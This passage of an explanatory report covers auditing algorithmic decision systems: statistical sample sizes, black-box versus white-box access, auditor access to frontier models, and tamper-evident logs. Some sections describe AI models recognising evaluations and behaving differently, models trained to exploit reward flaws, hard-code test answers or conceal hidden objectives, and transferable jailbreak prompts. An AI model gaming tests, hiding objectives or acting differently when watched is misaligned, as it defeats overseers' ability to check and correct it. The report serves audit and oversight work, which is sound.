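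The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, and gave Black men lower scores than comparable candidates. If an employer accepted everyone above a certain score, these differences would change the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. An audit that varied gender alone could have reported the advantage for women and missed the penalty for Black men.

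The numbers come from particular model versions, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. They also depend on the instructions the researchers gave the models. An employer who used different instructions, or who combined the scores with other information, would need a separate audit.

### How many queries are enough

The size of that study makes sense once one calculates how many queries it takes to measure a small difference. To estimate an approval rate p to within a margin e, at 95 per cent confidence, an auditor needs about

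n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

randomly drawn applications. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, 95 per cent of which lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The auditor does not know p beforehand, so the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n. With a margin of 3 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 1,067. This number is the same whether the lender has a million applicants or a hundred million.

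A fairness audit estimates a rate for each group, so it needs 1,067 queries per group to keep the margin of error on each rate at 3 points. The margin on the gap between two groups is larger, at 3 × √2 or about 4.2 points, because both estimates contain errors. Doubling the number of queries per group brings it back to 3 points.

A different calculation applies when the auditor looks for failures that should never happen, such as approving an applicant with no income. Suppose 3,000 random tests produce no failures. If the true failure rate were q, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)^3000. That chance falls to 5 per cent when q is about 0.001, so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

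| What the auditor wants to establish | Random queries needed |
|---|---|
| One group's approval rate, within 3 points | 1,067 |
| The gap between two groups, within 3 points | 2,134 per group |
| The gap between two groups, within 1 point | about 19,200 per group |
| A failure rate below 0.1 per cent | 3,000 with no failure |
| A failure rate below 0.01 per cent | 30,000 with no failure |

A bound of 0.1 per cent still allows up to 1,000 failures among a million applicants, and it applies only to the population from which the auditor drew the tests. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 has an unusual combination of circumstances, and the lender wrongly refuses every such applicant. A sample of 3,000 would include none of them about 74 per cent of the time. If the auditor invented the applications and never thought of that combination, no number of tests would reveal the fault.

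Deliberately planted faults are harder still to find this way. A programmer could make the lender's system approve any application whose income ends in a particular string of digits. If one application in a million matched by chance, 3,000 random tests would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including a match. Kroll and colleagues note that tests generally reveal little about untested inputs, even ones that differ very slightly from those tested.

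Larger samples also do not show why a program gave its outputs. Kroll and colleagues list three reasons a program might treat two similar inputs differently. Its programmers may have written a special case for one of them, the two may fall into different categories for an ordinary reason, or the decision rule may be very sensitive to small changes. The example lender gives different answers at incomes of 0.59 and 0.60 because it has a threshold, but a lender with a special rule against incomes of 0.59 would give the same two answers.

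### Who has to prove what

After collecting the answers, an auditor still has to reach a verdict. Cen and Alur propose treating the audit as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for deciding whether data contradict an assumption. The assumption, called the null hypothesis, stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough. Cen and Alur compare it to a legal presumption because whoever wants to overturn it bears the burden of proof.

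They write the requirement as a function g of the decision rule f, defined so that the rule complies if g(f) is zero or less. If a regulator allows the lender's approval rates to differ by at most 5 percentage points, then

g(f) = |approval rate without the flag − approval rate with the flag| − 0.05.

The auditor may presume that the lender complies and look for evidence that g(f) is above zero, or presume that the lender does not comply and require evidence that g(f) is zero or less.

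The choice of presumption can decide the outcome. Suppose an auditor submits 1,067 random applications per group, roughly half succeed, and the observed gap is 6 points. At a 5 per cent error rate, the auditor can reject a presumption of compliance only if the observed gap is above about 8.6 points, and a presumption of non-compliance only if it is below about 1.4. The 6-point gap lies between these limits, so the lender passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes non-compliance. With four times as many queries, the presumption would decide the outcome only for gaps between about 3.2 and 6.8 points.

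The presumption also affects what an operator will disclose. A lender presumed compliant has no reason to volunteer data, since more evidence can only hurt it, while a lender presumed non-compliant has to provide enough evidence to clear itself.

An audit of this kind, like a code checker, can raise false alarms and miss faults. When the auditor presumes compliance, these errors are called false positives and false negatives. The auditor sets the tolerated rate of false positives in advance, here 5 per cent, and then looks for the test that misses the fewest violations. If applicants' incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the example lender's true gap is 10 points, twice what the regulator allows. The audit with 1,067 separate applications per group would still clear the lender about a quarter of the time. With 1,067 matched pairs, the auditor would almost always catch the violation, because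 pairing removes income differences from the comparison.

Cen and Alur show what happens when a law leaves these choices open. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools every year. The city's rules call for enough past data to make the audit "statistically significant", but do not specify a null hypothesis. A test can give significant evidence only against its null hypothesis. If the auditor takes compliance as the null hypothesis and the employer does comply, no amount of data will reliably produce the required significance.

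The calculation also needs assumptions about how the evidence arose, which Cen and Alur call a model. The most important assumption here is the distribution of applicants. The lender's same decision rule produced a gap of 10 points when incomes were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 37.5 points when flagged applicants were poorer. An audit report that gives a gap without describing the test population is therefore incomplete.

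Testing many properties raises the number of false positives. An auditor who checks 20 independent properties of a fully compliant system, each at a 5 per cent error rate, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Datta and colleagues corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence from each experiment in a group. Repeated audits of one system raise the same problem and require tests designed for repeated auditing.

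### The dispute over auditing for discrimination

Kroll and colleagues call black-box auditing the least powerful of the available methods for understanding and verifying a system. They cite Datta and colleagues' study as an example of its difficulties, because the study could not identify a mechanism or show that its result would generalise. A tester who can see the code can choose better test cases and examine a system in small pieces.

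Kroll and colleagues add a legal argument based on the US Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The city of New Haven held a promotion exam for firefighters, and minority candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates. Fearing a lawsuit over disparate impact, the city refused to certify the results. The Court ruled that this discriminated against those who had passed, and that an employer could take such a step only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Kroll and colleagues infer that an operator who discovers a disparity by auditing might not be allowed to correct it. They regard fair design as the safest course, because the Court did not object to designing a test to be fair before anyone took it.

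In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, the law professor Pauline Kim (2017) argues that good design cannot replace auditing, because many causes of bias lie outside the code. Her example is a hiring system that predicts job performance. If it learned from ratings by prejudiced supervisors, it may work exactly as designed and still put women at a disadvantage.

Kroll and colleagues suggested hiring some low-scoring applicants at random, so that the system could learn from their performance. Kim objects that the same supervisors would rate these hires, so the extra data could reinforce the error. Only the actual outcomes show whether a system disadvantages a group, though she concedes that they do not show why.

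Kim also reads *Ricci* more narrowly. New Haven took promotions away from identifiable people who had prepared for an exam on announced terms. One of them, who was dyslexic, had paid someone to record the study materials. An employer who changes a hiring algorithm for future applicants takes nothing comparable from anyone, because no applicant has a legitimate expectation that the old version will stay in use. Kim cites two later cases in which courts rejected claims by white candidates, one after Buffalo's police department replaced a promotion exam and the other after the city of Mount Vernon let a list of eligible firefighters expire while its lawyers reviewed complaints.

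The two sides disagree less on the technical question than their conclusions suggest. Kroll and colleagues are right that black-box tests are poor at finding rare faults and at identifying causes. But this counts against auditing for discrimination only if the alternatives detect discrimination better, and they can do so only if someone can state the property to be checked precisely and the cause lies within the system. A proof that the example lender ignores postcodes would not reveal that the incomes it receives are wrong for one group. Disparate impact is a property of outcomes, so measuring outcomes is the direct way to find it.

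Kim's position depends on auditors knowing which applicants belong to which group. But Kroll and colleagues cite US credit rules that generally forbid lenders to ask about race or sex, and New York's rules for hiring audits exclude group membership that an employer has inferred. Auditors can invent applicants with known characteristics, but tests on them measure impact only if the invented population resembles the real one. Auditors also have to choose a measure of fairness. Kim notes that when one group violates parole more often than another, a prediction system cannot equalise correct predictions, false positives and false negatives between the groups at once.

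Kim has the stronger legal argument for changes that affect only future applicants. Her two cases support it, although they concerned exams and eligibility lists rather than algorithms. Her argument does not cover an operator who audits a batch of decisions and then reverses some of them based on race, which is much closer to what New Haven did. She also analyzes only employment law in detail, so a lender would need to check the relevant statute before assuming that her argument applies to credit.

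### Systems that can recognise a test

Every calculation so far assumes that the system treats test inputs the same way it treats real ones. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in laboratory emissions tests than on the road, so their laboratory results, though accurate, did not measure their emissions on the road.

Cen and Alur argue that AI systems are well suited to black-box audits because, unlike members of a hiring committee, they cannot misreport what they would do. This holds only if the operator uses the same system the auditor queried and the system cannot distinguish the auditor's queries from anyone else's. Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation among the unsolved problems.

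A system may have many clues that it is being tested. Datta and colleagues ran all their simulated users from one internet address, and they acknowledged that Google might have detected this and stopped varying its ads. That would have hidden an effect, so it could not explain the difference they found. They also considered whether Google discriminated only when someone was checking, but thought this would be odd.

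Recent language models can often pick up on such clues. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. In experiments published the same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found that models were less likely to act covertly against their instructions when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. A model trained on many test-like examples can learn to behave differently on inputs that resemble them, even if no programmer planned it, as programmers did at Volkswagen.

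Suppose a system recognises a share r of the tests and never fails on those, but fails at its normal rate q on the others. The auditor then measures a failure rate of (1 − r) × q. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three lets the auditor conclude only that this product is below about 0.1 per cent. If the system recognises 90 per cent of the tests, q could be as high as 1 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent, q could be 10 per cent, and if it recognises all of them, the tests put no limit on q. More tests of the same kind do not solve the problem, because the auditor does not know r.

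Auditors can make tests harder to recognise by making test applications look like real ones, sending them through ordinary accounts and spreading them over time. They can also compare test results with results in normal use, as researchers did when they tested diesel cars on the road. For the example lender, an auditor could check whether real and invented applicants with an income of 0.65 and the same postcode flag receive the same decisions. A mismatch would mean that the lender treats test applications differently, or that the auditor tested a different version from the one in use.

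## White-box testing and the dispute over access

A black-box tester who finds a mismatch between real and invented applications cannot tell what caused it. White-box testers also run the system, but they use its code and weights to choose the inputs, or measure what happens inside it.

### Choosing tests for the example lender

With the starting weights, the postcode flag lowers every score by 0.05, so it changes the decision only for applicants who would score from 0.50 to just under 0.55 without it (incomes from 0.6 to just under 0.7). The lender refuses both members of a matched pair below this range and approves both above it.

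Software testers call such ranges equivalence classes. Pairs with incomes of 0.3, 0.65 and 0.9 cover the lender's three classes. Testers usually add inputs at the boundaries, because a programmer who wrote "above 0.5" instead of "0.5 or above" would change the decision only for someone who scores exactly 0.5. Adding pairs at 0.59, 0.60, 0.69 and 0.70 brings the total to 14 applications.

A black-box auditor who sampled applicants at random needed about 19,200 applications per group to measure the gap in approval rates to within 1 point. An auditor with the weights can calculate the gap exactly. The flag costs 0.05 points of score and each unit of income adds 0.50, so the flag affects a range of incomes 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10 wide. If incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the gap is 10 points. The auditor then uses the 14 applications to check that the running system behaves as the disclosed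 weights predict. The black-box halving search needed no more applications than this, but it relied on an assumption about income that the white-box auditor can prove from the weights.

### Coverage

Equivalence classes help only if the tester knows all of them. Coverage tools help testers find missing classes by recording which parts of the code ran during testing. Random tests would almost certainly miss a planted rule that approves any application whose income ends in a certain string of digits. But a coverage report would show that the rule's branch never ran, and the tester could then read its condition and write an application that meets it.

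Full coverage does not guarantee correct results. Without the planted rule, the lender's code has one condition, and two unflagged applicants with incomes of 0.1 and 0.9 exercise both of its outcomes but reveal nothing about postcodes. Code coverage is even less informative for a neural network, which performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test runs almost all of the code. The numbers differ between inputs, so testers of neural networks measure those instead.

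### Gradients and activations

A gradient gives the rate at which an output changes as each input changes. For the lender's score it is 0.50 for income and −0.05 for the flag, whoever applies. In a neural network the gradient varies from input to input, and a tester can use it to search for failures:

1. Run the network on an input that it handles correctly, such as an application that it rightly refuses.
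2. Calculate the gradient of the score for every input value.
3. Change the values slightly in the direction that raises the score.
4. Repeat until the decision flips or the total change exceeds a set limit.

A tester without the weights can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, which takes 784 extra queries per step for a 28-by-28-pixel image. A tester with the weights can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. Estimating the gradient is even harder for a tester who sees only decisions, not scores, because most small changes don't alter the decision.

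*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. Gradients are harder to use on text, because a word cannot change by a small amount, but they can still guide which words to substitute. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person or a search limited to natural language would probably never find them. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running gradient searches on an open model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones.

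Activations are the intermediate values that a network computes between input and output. The nearest equivalent in the example lender is the score. At an income of 0.65, a tester who sees that an approved case scored 0.525 and a refused case scored 0.475 knows how close both were to the threshold. A large network has too many activations to read directly, so testers interpret them with tools such as probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some fact from the activations.

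Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might flatter its users' political views. To show that it does not, a black-box tester can only collect conversations in which the flattery is absent. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had declared themselves conservative or liberal. In practice a tester tries only a few classifiers, and another might have succeeded. If a classifier does detect the user's politics, this shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may not use it.

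A tester with full access can also fine-tune a copy of the model, which means training it further on a small number of examples. This can reveal whether harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove come back easily.

### The dominance argument

There is a simple argument that internal access can only help:

1. A white-box tester can send the same inputs to the same system as a black-box tester, and see the same outputs.
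2. The white-box tester is free to ignore everything else.
3. Therefore a white-box tester can reach any result that a black-box tester can.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove a version of this. Their auditor predicts a model's yes-or-no answers to new inputs after seeing some earlier answers and perhaps the model's own explanation. Let A be the highest accuracy that any method of prediction could achieve with this evidence, and B the highest accuracy with an internal measurement added. Then

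0 ≤ B − A ≤ √(I / 2)

where I is the information that the measurement adds about the answer, beyond what the auditor's other evidence and the new input already provide. The left side is the dominance argument, and the right side limits the benefit. If I is 0.02 nats (a fair coin toss carries about 0.69), accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. For an auditor who already knows both of the lender's thresholds exactly, I is zero and the weights cannot improve the predictions.

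The proof compares the best possible predictors, and real auditors fall short of those. Their time is limited, so studying activations leaves less of it for running queries. They may lack the skill to interpret what they measure, or their tools may give misleading results. The first premise can also fail. An auditor who studies a copy of the weights in a laboratory may never test the live service, with its filters and latest update. A white-box tester also usually needs the operator's permission, while a black-box tester may need only an account, so auditors may have to give up some independence to get better evidence.

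### Searching for planted faults

Researchers test whether internal access helps in practice by planting a fault in a model and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used to train such models, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. This result fits the dominance argument, but it does not isolate the value of internal access, because the fourth team also lacked the training data.

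Human teams are hard to recruit, and they cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained copies of a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the model not to disclose it, which produced 56 models. They tested the agent in 13 configurations. It could chat with the model in all of them, and most added one other tool. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every model.

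With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best additional tool was a black-box tool that used a second model to write many varied texts for the target to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent, and two similar tools raised it to 53.2 and 51.6 per cent.

The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Among models with the weaker training against confession, the five tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on those that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference on those that had learned it from example conversations. On models with the stronger training against confession, agents with white-box tools did between 3.5 and 3.8 points worse than agents that could only chat.

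The worst of these tools was honesty steering, which adds a pattern to a model's activations to make its answers more truthful. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent because steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent trusted the tool and followed these false leads. The agent could still do everything the chat-only agent could, so the dominance argument is right that it *need* not have done worse.

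Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people or models can label, had mixed results. In one model with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 in 16 runs, while two black-box tools raised them to 15. In models that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to tests, the autoencoders picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agents did not work out what was wrong.

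AuditBench compares individual tools, not levels of access, and an auditor with white-box access could also use the best black-box tool. Some of the black-box tools also need more than an ordinary chat window, such as the ability to submit text without the usual chat format. But Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar ranking in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three families of models to keep secrets, and black-box methods were the most effective in every family, though white-box methods also helped.

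### Decisions made from ten fields

The models in *Pando* are closer to a lender. Each of the 720 models takes ten named fields and makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule that uses one to four of them. An AI auditor saw a model's decisions in ten randomly chosen cases and had to predict its decisions in others. The table gives the auditor's accuracy for three groups of models, which differed in how the researchers had trained them to explain their decisions.

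| Auditor's evidence | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cases only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Cases and the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Cases and the best gradient tool | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

An auditor who could rely on honest explanations would do best to ask for them. Gradients helped when the explanations were missing or false. Three other white-box methods brought no reliable gain: sparse autoencoders; the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words; and circuit tracing, which maps the features that lead to an output.

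Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason in the importance scores the tools gave each field. After allowing for the field's identity and value, whether it belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56 per cent of the variation in the best gradient tool's scores, compared with about 2 per cent or less for tools that did not use gradients. Logit-lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. An auditor of the example lender would be in a similar position if they found the postcode flag in the computer's memory but not the weight attached to it.

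The gradient tool's advantage was about 10 points when the auditor had only three cases, and it shrank as the number of cases grew. The auditor also could not choose the cases. An auditor who can choose them, as in the halving search for the lender's thresholds, might need internal tools less.

Results also depend on how researchers build their test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models by another method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had improved most, so its poor performance may partly reflect damage from the original training. The same researchers planted biases in medical models and had an AI auditor examine 163 of them. All three of their white-box tools helped the auditor find a racial bias, a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients, but steering made its findings about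 an age bias worse. Nobody knows which of these artificial models a commercial system most resembles, so success on one set is weak evidence that a tool will work elsewhere.

### How much access auditors should get

Casper and colleagues divide access more finely than the usual pair of terms. Applied to the example lender, their categories look like this:

| Access | What the auditor gets | Example lender |
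|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Approval or refusal |
| Grey-box | Some internal values as well | The score, such as 0.525 |
| White-box | All weights and activations, and the ability to fine-tune | 0.20, 0.50 and −0.05 |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documents and internal test results | The reason for marking certain postcodes |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. Queries also do not show which component is at fault, so a developer may correct the tested cases and leave the cause in place. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the scrutiny required, and do not demand full access for every audit. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had,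 since readers cannot interpret the results without knowing it.

Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum and ask what would justify more. An auditor could instead receive the training data, the training procedure or the model's design without its weights, but each of these can produce many different models. Only access to the trained model shows how the system behaves, and black-box access is the weakest form of such access. Black-box access exposes few secrets, and the same tests still work after the developer changes the model's design.

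Further access is justified when, for example, an audit concerns the developer's choices. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system began to give emotional reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists did not find until 2019 that posts that drew angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company examine its choice of weights.

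Cen and Alur agree with Casper and colleagues that black-box tests have blind spots. They differ mainly on whether an auditor has to justify each additional form of access. The lender example supports choosing access according to the property being examined. Fourteen queries can show that postcode affects decisions, finding a planted rule about digits may require the code, and only documents or staff can explain why the lender marked those postcodes. In the experiments with planted faults, good black-box tools often beat internal ones, which gives Cen and Alur some support but is no reason to refuse internal access. In Pando, the best gradient tool was more useful than the models' own explanations when those were missing or false, and an auditor cannot tell beforehand whether an explanation is true.

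### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Developers worry that auditors will leak or misuse what they learn. Even limited access can expose a trade secret. The example lender's system is so small that grey-box access, which would return scores along with decisions, would amount to white-box access. An auditor could work out every weight from three queries. An unflagged applicant with no income scores 0.20, which is w0. An unflagged applicant with an income of 1 scores 0.70, so w1 is 0.50. A flagged applicant with no income scores 0.15, so w2 is −0.05.

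Large models are harder to copy, but the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size and parts of its architecture (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Evaluators who can fine-tune a model may learn how to get past its safeguards, and those who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Supervising them also takes staff time. The law also limits access. Cen and Alur point out that California's privacy act does not require businesses to disclose trade secrets in their risk assessments, and that European regulators may handle personal data only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

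Casper and colleagues reply that a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. They also describe ways to grant internal access without handing over the weights. An auditor could send programs to run on the developer's servers and receive only the results, perhaps after developing the tests on a mock model. Some results would let the auditor reconstruct the weights, so somebody would have to settle disputes over which requests are safe. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's premises, under confidentiality agreements. On-site inspection has precedents in other industries; the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors for nuclear facilities. Charnock and colleagues also discuss cryptographic tools and secure hardware that would hide sensitive data during an audit, but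 these probably need to become more efficient before auditors can rely on them for large models.

### What outside auditors receive in 2026

Most outside auditors of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, still get much less than white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals, source code and training data as highly limited, with third-party access left to the developer's discretion. Auditors also get little time. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

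The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information and might suit a minor update. AL2 adds access to some of the model's internal values and provides substantial information, for models with significantly greater capabilities. AL3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information, and could apply when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation.

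Anthropic has since given one evaluator broader access. On 15 October 2026 it announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without prior approval. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. It therefore lacks white-box access in Casper and colleagues' sense, but it has considerable outside-the-box access that earlier evaluators did not have.

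Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Both companies also choose their own reviewers. OpenAI has also promised to embed outside assessors, but in October it was still finalising the contracts, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which appears to reprint a CNBC article.

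## Ex-post audit: what a trustworthy record shows

An auditor can learn how a system would treat an applicant by reading its code and running tests, but finding out how it treated a past applicant requires evidence from the time of the decision, usually a log. The calculations here again assume that the example lender keeps its starting weights, because a log is much harder to use when the rule changes between decisions.

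### What an entry has to contain

Suppose the lender refuses a woman who has an income of 0.65 and lives in a marked postcode, and she complains a year later. An auditor can check the refusal by replaying it. Her score was 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.475, which is below 0.5, so the lender applied its rule correctly. The auditor needs six items to establish this:

| Item | Her entry | Why the auditor needs it |
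|---|---|---|
| Input | Income 0.65, flag 1 | To have something to put into the formula |
| Code version | The version with a threshold of 0.5 | A threshold of 0.45 would have meant approval |
| Weights | 0.20, 0.50 and −0.05 | Other weights would give another score |
| Random values | None | Otherwise staff could attribute a decision to chance |
| Output | Score 0.475, refused | To compare with the replayed result |
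| Time | 3 March, 14:05 | To find out which version was in use |

Random values matter because some systems use chance deliberately. The lender might approve one in ten of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, to learn whether they repay. This woman could then be either approved or refused. Kroll and colleagues point out that an auditor has to accept any outcome that some random value could have produced, however unlikely. An employee could therefore approve a friend and attribute the approval to chance, unless the log recorded the random value and someone else had chosen it.

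A complete entry also lets the auditor change one item and replay the decision. Without the flag, the woman would have scored 0.525 and received the loan. The auditor can repeat this for every application in the log, which amounts to a paired test on real applicants instead of invented ones.

### What organisations should record, and what they do record

A replay checks only the calculation, so if a clerk typed the wrong income, it reproduces the refusal without revealing the mistake. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that problems often start outside the model, so organisations should keep records of the whole process around it. They base this on English administrative law. When a court reviews an official's decision, it mostly asks whether the process was lawful rather than whether the outcome was right. For example, it checks whether the official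 considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant.

Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages. For the example lender, the records might cover:

- **Commissioning:** why the lender wanted to mark certain postcodes, and who approved the list.
- **Model building:** which past loans the starting weights came from.
- **Decision-making:** each application and decision, including manual data entry and any changes by staff.
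- **Investigation:** earlier audits, their findings and what the lender did about them.

They stress that records of the decision-making stage have to show what actually happened, because daily practice often departs from written procedures. But they advise against recording everything, because that would take a lot of storage, expose personal data and leave reviewers with more material than they could use. They want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people likely to read them.

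This advice gives the operator some power over later audits, since nobody can review what the operator left out as irrelevant. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete records can make a problem appear to be in the wrong place. For a small scoring system, the six items needed for a replay take up so little storage that cost is a poor reason to omit any of them.

Many developers log much less than this. Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 GitHub projects whose developers used or discussed tools for privacy, fairness, explanation or security. These developers were therefore probably more attentive than most. The researchers sampled 340 logging instructions from the projects' code and sorted them by what they recorded. Of these, 73.2 per cent recorded no measurement and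 were mostly debugging messages. Another 14.1 per cent recorded training settings, 5.0 per cent performance and 4.4 per cent weights. The researchers could not classify the remaining 3.2 per cent.

Among the instructions the study could classify, none recorded a fairness measure, although 14 of the projects used fairness tools. By the rule of three, the true share of instructions that record one is probably below about 1 per cent. The study is weaker evidence about records of individual decisions because it counted measurements. An instruction that logged an applicant's income and the lender's answer might have been placed in the "no metric" group.

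Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents, such as the times of each use and the database searched, only for remote biometric identification. Elsewhere, the Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. If no other law required longer storage, the woman who complained after a year might find that the lender had deleted her entry.

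These duties were to apply to credit scoring from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Article 12 does not require operators to make their logs hard to falsify.

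### How a lender could rewrite its log

Intruders often delete or alter logs to hide how they got into a system. Kroll and colleagues explain that operators therefore restrict access to important logs or send them to a separate machine. This protects the logs from intruders and junior staff, but not from an operator who controls both machines.

A replay may not expose the forgery either. The example lender could hide its postcode penalty by changing w2 from −0.05 to 0 in every entry and lowering each flagged applicant's recorded income by 0.10. The woman's entry would then show an income of 0.55, and her score would still be 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.475. This works for every flagged applicant with an income of at least 0.10. An auditor who replayed the log would find that every decision followed from a rule that ignored postcodes. The lender could also delete the woman's entry, and all the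 others would still replay correctly.

### Hash chains

Cryptographers have developed several ways to make such changes detectable. The simplest uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a number of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

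1. The lender hashes entry 1 to get h1.
2. It joins h1 to entry 2 and hashes the result to get h2.
3. It joins h2 to entry 3 and hashes the result to get h3, and continues in the same way.

The latest hash therefore depends on every entry so far. If someone alters entry 2, h2 changes, and so do all the hashes after it.

The chain alone does not stop the lender from altering an entry, because the lender can recompute a million hashes in seconds and present the new chain as the original. To detect this, someone outside the company has to hold a hash from before the change. For example, the lender could send its latest hash to a regulator every midnight. It could still rewrite the current day's entries, but any change to an earlier day's entries would produce a hash that did not match the regulator's copy.

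### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inconvenient for an applicant who wants to check that her own entry is in the log. She would need all the later entries to recompute the latest hash, and these contain other people's data. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, solves this by combining hashes in pairs:

1. The lender hashes each entry separately.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
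3. It pairs up the results and hashes them again, until only one hash is left. This is the root, which the lender publishes.

In a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, the lender hashes A and B together, hashes C and D together, and then combines the two results into the root. If the woman's entry is B, she needs only the hash of A and the combined hash of C and D to check it. She hashes her own entry, combines that hash with the hash of A, then combines the result with the hash for C and D, and compares the final hash with the published root.

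Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof that it contains a given record, so 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, are enough for a log of 1,048,576 records. A similarly short proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Web browsers such as Chrome rely on public logs of this type to help expose fraudulent website certificates.

Everyone has to see the same root. Otherwise the lender could keep two trees and give one root to the regulator and another to the applicants. The proof can also leak information. The woman received the hash of entry A, which belongs to another applicant. If incomes have two decimal places, there are only 202 possible entries, so she could hash each one and find the match. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

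### Commitments made before the decisions

The same random number turns a hash into a commitment, because outsiders can no longer work out the data by trying each possibility. To open the commitment, the lender discloses the data and the random number (the opening key), and anyone can then recompute the hash.

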